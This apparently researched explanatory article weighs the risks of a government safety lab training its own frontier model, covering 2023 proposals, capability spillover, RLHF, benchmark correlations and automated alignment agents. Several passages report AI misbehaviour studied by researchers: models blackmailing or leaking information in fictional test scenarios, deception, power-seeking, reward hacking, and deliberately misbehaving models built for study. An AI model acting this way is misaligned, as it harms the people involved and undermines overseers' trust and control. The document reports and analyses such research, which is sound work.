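# Risks of a government safety lab training its own frontier AI model

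## What would it mean for a government safety lab to train its own frontier model?

A government safety lab is a state-run or state-controlled laboratory whose stated purpose is research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Britain and the United States each have one, and both mainly test models that companies have built. Since 2023, several researchers, entrepreneurs and policy writers have proposed a public laboratory, national or international, that would train its own model at or beyond the level of the best commercial systems and study the model's internal workings. The proposals differ on what the laboratory would build, who would control it and whether anyone else could keep building such models.

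### Models, weights and training runs

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The frontier moves quickly. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) remarked in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available.

A frontier model is a very large mathematical function. It takes text in the form of numbers and combines them with billions of learned numbers, called weights, to predict the text that should follow. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without having paid to develop it.

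The training run is the computation that produces the weights, which start out random. The computer has the model predict the next word in a passage of text, compares the prediction with the actual word, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Later rounds teach the model to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse harmful requests. Developers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations. One of the proposals below would ban companies from runs above 10^24 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 32 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips, with no loss of efficiency, would take a little over a day.

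### Why control the training

How much a safety researcher can learn about a model depends on her access to it. Through an application programming interface (API), she can send the model text and test how it responds, but the company keeps the weights. If she has the weights, she can also try to work out what different parts of the network do, which is called mechanistic interpretability. If she controls the training run, she can save copies of the model as it learns, change the data or design and compare the result with an unaltered version, and stop the run if something worrying appears.

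Much safety work does not require control over training. Ho and colleagues judged that evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) can be done through an API. Interpretability research requires a model's weights and architecture, but they thought it might not need those of the latest and most sensitive models. A public laboratory could therefore do a good deal of safety work with API access and older models on loan, so the argument for a public training run has to rest on the work that cannot be done this way.

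In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond suggested two kinds of models that a government lab could train. The first would be trained to behave badly on purpose so that researchers could simulate possible AI failures, an idea Hammond took from the researcher Paul Christiano and thought too risky for a private entity. The second would give up some performance to be easier to understand, and companies have little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on such models. To show how poorly researchers understood existing models, Hammond cited an experiment in which OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation of every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons received explanations that accounted for at least 80% of their behavior. GPT-2's weights were public, however, so this result does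 not show that a government has to train a new model.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that a system can improve rapidly during training, so testing the finished model may come too late, and somebody with the power to abort the run must monitor it. This is a good argument for oversight of large runs but a weaker one for a state model, because a regulator inside a company's data center could in principle monitor the run.

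There is also the matter of dependence. A laboratory that studies other people's models works on other people's terms. Ho and colleagues expected hard negotiations over access, because participants with deep access could copy the weights, imitate the model from its outputs or learn how to replicate it, and these are assets on which the developers' business depends. A model of the laboratory's own would remove the need to ask. (Safety-focused companies make a related argument for building frontier models themselves.)

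### Four proposals from 2023

In April 2023, the British technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth described an "Island" in a Financial Times essay titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*, a July 2023 policy paper from the London AI company Conjecture, summarizes the idea as moving research on powerful, autonomous AI systems out of private firms and into a highly secure facility with multinational backing and supervision. Companies were already doing this work, and the Island would put it under the control of a group of states.

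Hammond made his call a few weeks later, first in Politico and then in the longer post for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. His project would be national. The US government would build data centers with an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks, and the Department of Energy or a civilian agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would oversee them. Companies would sort their work into tiers modeled on those for biological laboratories:

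- Green covers low-risk work with existing models, which companies could continue as before.
- Orange covers models incrementally more powerful than GPT-4. Companies would have to disclose their plans in confidence, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the weights closed.
- Red covers the most dangerous research, including the largest training runs, which could take place only in the secured government data centers.

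Hammond compared the red tier to gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a pathogen new abilities to study it. Companies would do their own red-tier work there under official oversight and follow a shared plan for creating and testing the most powerful models so far.

Hammond wrote that the government should pay for systems "far more powerful than what is currently economical by private actors", because only then could it learn of new capabilities years ahead. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $200 million at most, and the original Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's dollars. Hammond thought several billion would be enough to push the method to its limit. He conceded that such a run might lead straight to superintelligence, but he preferred to find that out under controlled conditions. The program would also include a cloud platform where the government could train models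 for its own administrative needs.

The best-known objection to Hammond's plan is to its Manhattan Project analogy. According to *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, Kaushik and Korda argued that the Manhattan Project had a single goal, whereas thousands of AI safety researchers hold thousands of views on what safety means and how to achieve it. Hammond's plan includes both a crash program with one deliverable and a shared facility where different groups run different experiments. The objection applies to the first but is weaker against the second.

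In July 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed an AI Safety Project that would not train its own frontier models. They based it on CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, and ITER, the international fusion reactor in France. The Project would have its own engineers and large computing resources, and would get its models through agreements with leading developers. A separate body, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would develop or acquire frontier systems and spread access to them. The two bodies could overlap, since Ho and colleagues expected a Collaborative to do safety research as well, and thought that with more resources it could easily become a world-leading safety project.

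Ho and two of his co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, one of the developers whose consent the Safety Project would need. They still acknowledged that the project might fail to secure enough access, and that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can watch developers build the systems they are trying to make safe. A government lab that trained its own model would avoid the access problem but make the staffing problem worse, since it would need people who can build frontier models as well as people who can study them.

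Hausenloy and colleagues went furthest, proposing a consortium, MAGIC, that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (The "AGI" in its name stands for artificial general intelligence, which has no settled definition but usually means a system that can outperform people at most economically valuable work.) An international treaty would create the consortium. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set size (the proposal suggests 10^24 operations) and require cloud-computing providers to enforce the ban. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which was never adopted, similarly called for an international authority with a monopoly over nuclear activities.

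The monopoly would let MAGIC take its time. It would begin by experimenting with the largest existing models, which were at the level of GPT-4 when the plan was written, and would try to build equally capable systems that are provably safe. It would move slowly to more capable systems only after succeeding, and if the proof failed it would stop and wait for new evidence. *Taking control* (2023), which contains a fuller version of the plan, adds that the consortium would be responsible for preventing others from illegally developing advanced AI. The whole design depends on the ban, because without it MAGIC would be under the same pressure to keep up as other developers.

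Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether the ban was politically feasible, but they did discuss how their proposed research program could be dangerous. MAGIC might find ways to get the same capability from smaller models, and anyone who applied those methods to the largest models could make them much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore wanted the consortium to vet its results before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. Member states could eventually deploy the systems that MAGIC judged controllable and share the economic gains.

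Writers often call these plans a "CERN for AI", a term that covers very different institutions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a CERN for Frontier AI, which would train frontier models safely and for broadly shared benefit, from a CERN for AI Safety, which would work on understanding and controlling AI systems. Newer proposals lean toward building AI systems. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* is a blueprint for a European institution that would build trustworthy AI, partly to remedy Europe's weakness in technology. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage preferred a growing coalition of companies and countries that would design secure chips and data centers together, speed up safety research and agree on a plan for scaling AI safely. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, argues that the most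 politically feasible version is a new lab trying to catch up, which would do little for safety.

### Safety projects and race projects

The phrase "Manhattan Project" has also been used for a quite different idea. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recounts. The commission's goal was for the United States to have AGI before China does, whereas for Hammond or Hausenloy and colleagues, success would mean finding out whether anyone can control such a system, even if the answer is no. Hammond hoped that if the problem proved too hard, his project would supply "a non-speculative basis for shutting it all down".

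A safety lab's frontier project would differ from other frontier projects in its purpose and its rules for stopping. Both kinds need the same chips, engineers and training runs, and one can turn into the other. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* considers the possibility that Washington will take greater control of AI development for national security reasons, and sets out seven features that would make a centralized project safer, including a plan for using automated systems in safety research. A government project might also use so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, which would amount to a ban without any law or formal nationalization.

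### What public institutes do now

In 2023 the British government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce with Hogarth as chair. "We have £100m to spend on AI safety", he wrote in his appeal for recruits, which *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest* reproduces. Conjecture urged the Taskforce to lead the way to a CERN for AI along the lines of Hogarth's Island, and Ho and colleagues noted that the Taskforce might become a multilateral effort to do safety research "or potentially even develop frontier AI systems". Its budget alone made developing frontier systems unlikely, since £100 million was then about $125 million, less than Hammond's upper estimate for a single GPT-4 training run.

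The Taskforce became the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose work with frontier models consists of testing. The Indian Express reported in October 2026 that developers give the institute access to models before deployment under voluntary agreements, and that its staff assess what the models can do, what risks they carry and how well their safeguards hold. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, also tests models that companies have built, so both bodies depend on companies for access to frontier models.

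Events in 2026 showed how much foreign testers' access to American models depends on the US government. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* reports that an executive order President Trump signed in early June provides for the National Security Agency to define a threshold of cyber capability, which will be classified and shared with developers. In September, the White House was reported to have asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. AISI published a letter the same month stating that, as Anthropic had made clear, no organization outside the United States had access to Anthropic's model Mythos 5.1.

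On October 5 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all the models, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 is among them. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan credited conversations with the US government and said he was very confident that testing would continue. But The Indian Express also quoted him as saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

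The episode strengthens the argument from dependence more for Britain than for the United States. An American lab has less need of its own model because its government can compel domestic companies to cooperate, as Hammond proposed. Britain has fewer resources for training one, since it is home to no major AI developer and a public training run would have to start without the staff and computing power that such a company brings. Talks restored at least part of the access within weeks, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier model, but they could not guarantee access to the next model, as training its own would for a state.

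The lab would also take on risks that a tester largely avoids. The training and the safety research that follows may make AI systems in general more capable. Rival states may see the lab's training runs as a bid for advantage and respond with larger ones. Foreign spies may steal the weights the state paid to create. The government may also start using the model for purposes other than research, in its offices or armed forces.

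## Does safety research on a frontier model also make AI more capable?

A capability spillover is a general improvement in AI capabilities that results from work meant for safety. Some overlap is hard to avoid because safety researchers and paying customers both want models that follow instructions, give accurate answers and behave predictably. A government lab's spillover would speed up AI development only if the lab found something the leading developers did not already know and those developers obtained it. They could read about its training methods or alignment techniques, tune their models to its published tests, use its software, or hire its staff.

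### The safety-capabilities balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed judging safety work by its effect on capability as well as safety. Work that raises a model's score on a safety test may also make the model smarter, which they call a "capabilities externality". They think this has a mixed effect on overall safety, because a smarter model makes fewer mistakes but can do more damage if somebody misuses it or loses control of it.

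The safety-capabilities balance is how safe a model is relative to how capable it is. Hendrycks and Mazeika also call it a ratio but give no formula. A technique improves the balance if it makes models safer than they would have become anyway as they grew more capable. To show this, a researcher has to measure the technique's effect on both a safety score and ordinary performance, such as accuracy at classifying images. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, or spotting inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers are generally better at it, but some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy.

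The usual argument for a government frontier model is that researchers need highly capable models to study their dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika rejected a version of this argument. They replied that many neglected safety problems do not require greater capabilities, that plenty of other people are already working on capabilities, and that safety researchers can study the better models that the rest of the field builds. They were also unconvinced by groups that want to race ahead because they trust their own motives. They thought a large lead over the whole field would be very hard to keep, and that the money might reduce risk more if it went to safety research.

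The advice to let others build the models depends on researchers being able to study them. It is therefore a stronger argument against an American lab than against a British one, because the US government can compel access.

### Training methods

A lab that trains its own model has to learn how to train it well, and that knowledge is useful to anyone else who trains models. Safety projects much smaller than a frontier training run already raise this issue. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a grant to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are studying a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Researchers find it hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach with today's optimizers, and a more predictable optimizer might let them steer a model toward aligned behavior. The project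 will also test whether a change to part of the model's design can "speed up convergence and improve performance". If it can, developers would get better models for the same computing power.

Companies could learn of a result like this from an ordinary research paper. They would probably notice it quickly, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all help fund the program, with OpenAI providing £5.6 million of the £27 million total. A full training run would produce many more such findings, about which data to use, how to keep thousands of chips working together and how to recover when a run goes wrong. A lab well behind the frontier would mostly rediscover what the leading companies already knew, so this risk matters most for a lab that is level with them.

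Training models to misbehave, as Hammond wanted a government lab to do, may also require new capabilities. Researchers learn most from such a model if it misbehaves for the same reasons that a dangerous future system would. A critic of this kind of work has argued that the more closely the model resembles the future system, the more it must share the abilities that make that system dangerous. To study how an AI system deceives its overseers over several weeks, for example, a lab would need a system that can carry out plans for that long.

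### Alignment techniques and the case of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety technique that became commercial. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the one they prefer in each pair. Developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict these choices. They then adjust the original model by trial and error so that its answers get high scores from the reward model.

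Paul Christiano, who did much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, recalled in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023) that he first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full time in 2017. He was interested in harder problems, such as how people could supervise an AI system whose work they cannot judge without help from other AI systems. Most researchers he talked to thought that training AI with expensive human judgments was impractical even in the simplest case, so he set out to show that the simplest case worked.

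The first project succeeded and OpenAI published it. Geoffrey Irving, who joined in mid-2017, thought language models were the most important place to apply the method, and in 2018 he started a larger team that did so. A follow-up paper brought the method close to production quality, and Ryan Lowe led the work to use it in OpenAI's products. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by the following January and could not recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster.

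Christiano's defense was partly that RLHF had not mattered much commercially. He argued that a chatbot trained to imitate good human-written conversations would have been nearly as good. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3 in 2020. He also argued that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became profitable. He guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

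Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only real difference between ChatGPT and earlier models, and that it removed an obstacle to selling chatbots, their tendency to say offensive things. He estimated that ChatGPT had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and he thought it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

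The evidence available at the time did not settle the matter. OpenAI had released one model fine-tuned on highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF, and Christiano said that comparisons between them showed real but modest differences. Microsoft then released a Bing chatbot that became hostile to some users. Habryka saw this as a sign of what happens without RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft had probably trained the model badly, and the claim that it had not used RLHF was an outsider's guess.

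The two disagreed less once they gave numbers. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AGI) by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks. These are well-informed guesses, made before most of the investment that followed ChatGPT. But even Habryka, the critic, estimated that the most famous spillover from safety research sped up AGI by only a few months.

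Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF would have been a bad idea even if RLHF did speed up AI progress. If chatbots had stayed crude for longer, people would have underestimated the technology, and progress would have been more sudden once they recognized its potential. He also thought that most of the useful safety work would happen when researchers had systems close to being dangerous, so time gained earlier was worth less. Habryka's side replied that a race between Google and Microsoft makes regulation harder and brings in companies less careful than the existing labs.

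A government lab, unlike OpenAI, has no product team. At OpenAI, RLHF passed from safety researchers to product builders within the company. A public lab's techniques would have to reach companies through papers or departing staff, which would probably slow spillover. RLHF was public for about five years before it reached a mass-market product, though language models were also much weaker for most of that time. But Christiano's general reason for expecting small spillovers was that safety researchers are a small share of the field and are not trying to speed it up. A state that spent several billion dollars on a training run, as Hammond proposed, would no longer be a small share. Christiano also thought the better argument against the early safety teams was that they helped train language models, which a government frontier lab would also do.

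His experience also gives some support to the case for such a lab. He had expected more ambitious methods, in which AI systems debate each other or break a hard question into easier ones, to start working on fairly small models, but he underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100. He said he might have done better to work on other things until larger models were available, which is much the same as Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice.

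### Tests that become targets

A public lab that publishes a safety test gives developers a target. If the easiest way to get a better score is to build a more capable model, the test encourages capability work and lets companies present the result as safety progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how many safety tests have this problem in *Safetywashing*.

The team collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and put the results on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighted combination of tests that best separated the models. A model's capability score is the sum of its scaled test results, each multiplied by the test's weight. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Finally, the team ranked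 the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
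| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions correctly | 0.78 |
| TAP | Resists automated attempts to get around its safeguards | −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behavior in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

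The general ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and several of the safety tests correlated with general ability about as strongly. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem.

The role of a safety test can change. GPQA's creators hoped it would help researchers learn how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses it as half of its measure of general knowledge.

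The negative correlations are one reason to study frontier models. Flattery and dangerous knowledge got worse as models became more capable, so a lab with only older models would see less of them. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to focus on problems that greater scale will not solve. However, the study shows only that more capable models do better on many safety tests, not that work on those tests makes models more capable. A researcher can improve a model's score on a capability-like test without changing its general ability, and the only way to know whether that has happened is to measure both.

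Later measurements find a weaker link, at least for tests of how models behave. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 in fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, those with higher knowledge scores did worse, with a correlation of −0.44, but this shrank to −0.16 when the team extended the comparison to 40. For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.34 when the team added models in a similar way. The samples are small enough that both changes could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company had made them. In the fictional scenarios, Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%.

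*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on a popular chatbot leaderboard. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), models with more general knowledge resisted attacks better across ten languages, but the link almost disappeared after adjusting for average differences between models and between languages. These results suggest that much of a model's behavior depends on its developer's choices, independent of its capability. For a public lab, publishing tests of behavior could therefore carry less risk of encouraging capability work than publishing tests of knowledge or accuracy.

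### Research tools

Safety researchers also build software, and the British institute already supplies some of it to a leading developer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran their behavioral audits with Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation framework. Evaluation software is as useful for testing whether a model has become better at programming as for testing whether it lies.

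The study itself is about a more powerful kind of tool, AI agents that do alignment research. Each agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to correct one of ten failures:

- sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who is wrong
- complying with jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing
- seeking power
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source does not support
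- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success without doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. A monitoring system checked the agent's code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests. The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. Raising a model from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, would close half of the gap to 1. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

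The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a safety test that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, each with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, to spend up to eight hours developing methods. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%.

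The comparison favored the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check on general ability, which suggests that the rules were hard to satisfy on the first try. The study is better evidence that agents can try many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour in model costs compared with the $150 an hour paid to the human researchers.

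The methods that the agents found do not appear to have made the models more capable. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge mostly held steady, while the models' ability to follow detailed instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The study's check on general ability did not flag these drops, as it could only catch losses of more than about 11 to 13 points.

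Apart from the safety tests, nothing in the agents' procedure is specific to safety, so replacing those tests with tests of mathematics or programming would produce a system for improving capability. Chen and colleagues did not try this, but they warned that alignment might improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. A program can check a mathematical answer at once, whereas failures such as slow deception may appear only after days of work. Such tools are probably at least as useful for capability research as for safety research, although half-hour experiments on small models cannot replace the large runs that frontier development also needs.

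A public lab that built similar agents could pass them on by publishing the code, as safety researchers connected with Anthropic already do. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, released the code for agents that study how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, released an agent that corrects safety failures. The leading developers would probably gain little from a government version because, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), frontier models already help develop their successors. Smaller companies, which have not built such systems, would gain more.

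### Staff

People who have worked on a frontier training run know things that never appear in papers, including which ideas failed. If they leave for a company, they take that knowledge with them. The small group behind RLHF spread to other companies in this way. Dario Amodei, who was Christiano's manager at OpenAI and persuaded him to use feedback from real people, now runs Anthropic. Irving went to Google DeepMind. Jan Leike, who took over the team when Christiano left in 2021, is now a co-author of Anthropic's work on automated researchers. Habryka said he would find it easier to believe RLHF was inevitable if teams with no connection to Christiano's had also built it.

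People also move into government. Christiano later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Irving became chief scientist of its British counterpart. A lab that trained its own model would have to hire many engineers from companies, and at first the companies would already know most of what those engineers knew. The risk of spillover would grow as the lab made more discoveries of its own and its staff became attractive to higher-paying employers.

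### What the lab could withhold

Training methods would be the easiest findings to keep secret, and keeping them secret would do the least harm, because developers do not need them to act on a warning about how models behave. Secrecy would still make it harder for outside scientists to check the lab's experiments, especially those that depend on details of the training.

Alignment techniques are much harder to withhold, because the lab develops them for others to use. The public uses the companies' models, and a technique the lab keeps secret does not make those models safer. The lab could share techniques confidentially with the leading developers, which would keep them from smaller firms and rival states, but any gain in capability would then go to the companies best able to use it.

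The lab could publish test scores but keep the questions secret. Chen and colleagues similarly hid one safety test from their agents, and found that improvement on a single visible test did not carry over to other situations. A secret test therefore stays informative for longer, though developers and other scientists have to take the lab's word that it is a good one. Keeping research tools private would mainly hurt university researchers, since the leading companies can build their own. Secrecy rules can limit what former employees disclose, but those employees still have the knowledge they gained, and strict rules would deter some of the people the lab needs to hire.

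The lab could also decide case by case, publishing a technique only after checking that it improves safety without improving general ability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. But such a check can only measure a technique's effect on existing models. In mid-2017, Christiano and a colleague tried RLHF on a small language model, and the results did not look promising enough to pursue at a larger scale. A reviewer who relied on that experiment would have approved RLHF for publication, five years before the release of ChatGPT, which was trained with it.

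## Does a lab that trails the frontier add anything to it?

A government safety lab could limit its effect on AI progress by staying behind the companies. Its lag is how many months its best model is behind the best model anywhere. If a company releases a model in January and the lab builds an equally capable one in July, the lab is six months behind. The lab's marginal capability is what the world's AI systems can do only because the lab exists.

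A lab that trails the frontier does not improve on the world's best model, but it can still add to what people can do without a company's controls. Companies monitor how customers use their models and can refuse requests or cut users off. A thief who copied the lab's weights, or a ministry that took over its model, would face none of those controls. The capability the lab adds therefore depends mostly on how its model compares with the best open-weight model, since anyone can already run a model with published weights outside its developer's control.

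A lab that stays further behind the frontier adds less to it, but its findings may also apply less to the newest models, whose behavior safety researchers mainly want to understand.

### Three, nine and eighteen months behind

The research institute Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-5.5 scores about 8 points more. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, or by about 15 points a year in an analysis that starts in April 2024.

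On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by the end of the month. It scored 157.3, while the best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. A lab nine months behind on that day would have had a model equal to the best one of October 2025. The other rows below are calculated the same way. The last column assumes a steady rise of 14 points a year instead of using the actual scores.

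| Lag | Best model that long before | Its score | Compared with Kimi K3 | Compared with Kimi K3, steady rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 1.2 above | 1.7 above |
| 9 months | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 7.0 below | 5.3 below |
| 18 months | o1 | 142.7 | 14.7 below | 15.8 below |

The table is illustrative, and its first row is the least certain. A lead of one or two points is too small to distinguish the lab's model from Kimi K3, whose true score Epoch AI puts between 154.7 and 159.7 with 90% confidence. A lab nine months behind would have a weaker model than one anyone could soon download. An open-weight model from Alibaba had passed o1's score a year earlier.

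How far open-weight models trail the best closed models depends on the date and the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026. With that gap, a lab three months behind the frontier would be 4 or 5 points ahead of any open-weight model. By December the gap was narrower on one measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models. Moonshot had already released that model's weights, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, so a lab three months behind would only have matched it.

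Open-weight models are further behind at hacking, which is one of the skills that would make a stolen model dangerous. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AISI, tested models on 70 tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The study also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

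In 2025 the institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months, so open-weight models were catching up. But its comparison ends before the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the newest closed models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, a lab three months behind it would have a hacking tool one to four months ahead of any public one.

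This weakens the case for a lab that stays six months or more behind. Its scientists could download a stronger model than they could build and study the weights directly, as AISI's Model Transparency team does for some of its work. They would not control how that model was trained, but many experiments that require such control can use small training runs.

Developers could also stop releasing open weights. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, expected security agencies to press them to stop once open models became dangerous enough. The best downloadable model would then become outdated, and a lab that stayed nine months behind the frontier would eventually have a better one.

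### What each lag would cost

It is cheaper to match an old model than a new one for two reasons. The companies' own training runs were smaller when they reached that level, and training methods have improved since, so the same result now takes less computing. Suppose that frontier training compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every *h* months. A lab *L* months behind then needs this share of the compute in today's largest runs:

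1 / (g^(L/12) × 2^(L/h))

Nobody knows precisely how fast frontier developers increase their compute or how fast training methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about three times as much compute for GPT-5 as for GPT-4, or growth of 1.6 times a year, and that xAI used about 24 times GPT-4's compute for Grok 4, or nearly four times a year. Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Researchers who compared language models from 2012 to 2023 estimated that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen.

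The table pairs the slow ends of both ranges (*g* = 1.6, *h* = 14), middle values (2.5 and 8) and the fast ends (4 and 5). Each cost is the middle share multiplied by the $1.1 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for the leading run of 2026.

| Lag | Slow progress | Middle | Fast progress | Cost of the run, middle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 77% | 61% | 47% | $670 million |
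| 9 months | 45% | 23% | 10% | $250 million |
| 18 months | 20% | 5% | 1% | $60 million |

These are rough illustrations, and real followers have sometimes done much better. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 9% of GPT-5's estimated compute and came within two points of it less than six months later. Even if better methods halve the compute needed every five months, the compute needed would have fallen only to about 45% of GPT-5's in that time. Part of the difference may be error in the estimate for GPT-5, and part may come from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. A safety lab could also use distillation if the companies allowed it.

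The final training run is also only part of the cost. In *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, estimated what a coalition of middle powers would have to spend to build a frontier lab from scratch. He called the published training costs of Chinese models "wildly misleading" because they leave out the experiments before the final run, the later stages of training, and the AI agents that now help with the research. His guess for the whole project was about $500 billion over four years, more than half of it for three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and the data centers to hold them. Leicht admitted that his numbers could be off by a lot. Even at a tenth of his total, a frontier lab would be mainly an industrial program, whereas the training run for a lab 18 months behind might fit into the budget of Britain's existing institute.

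### Is a trailing lab harmless?

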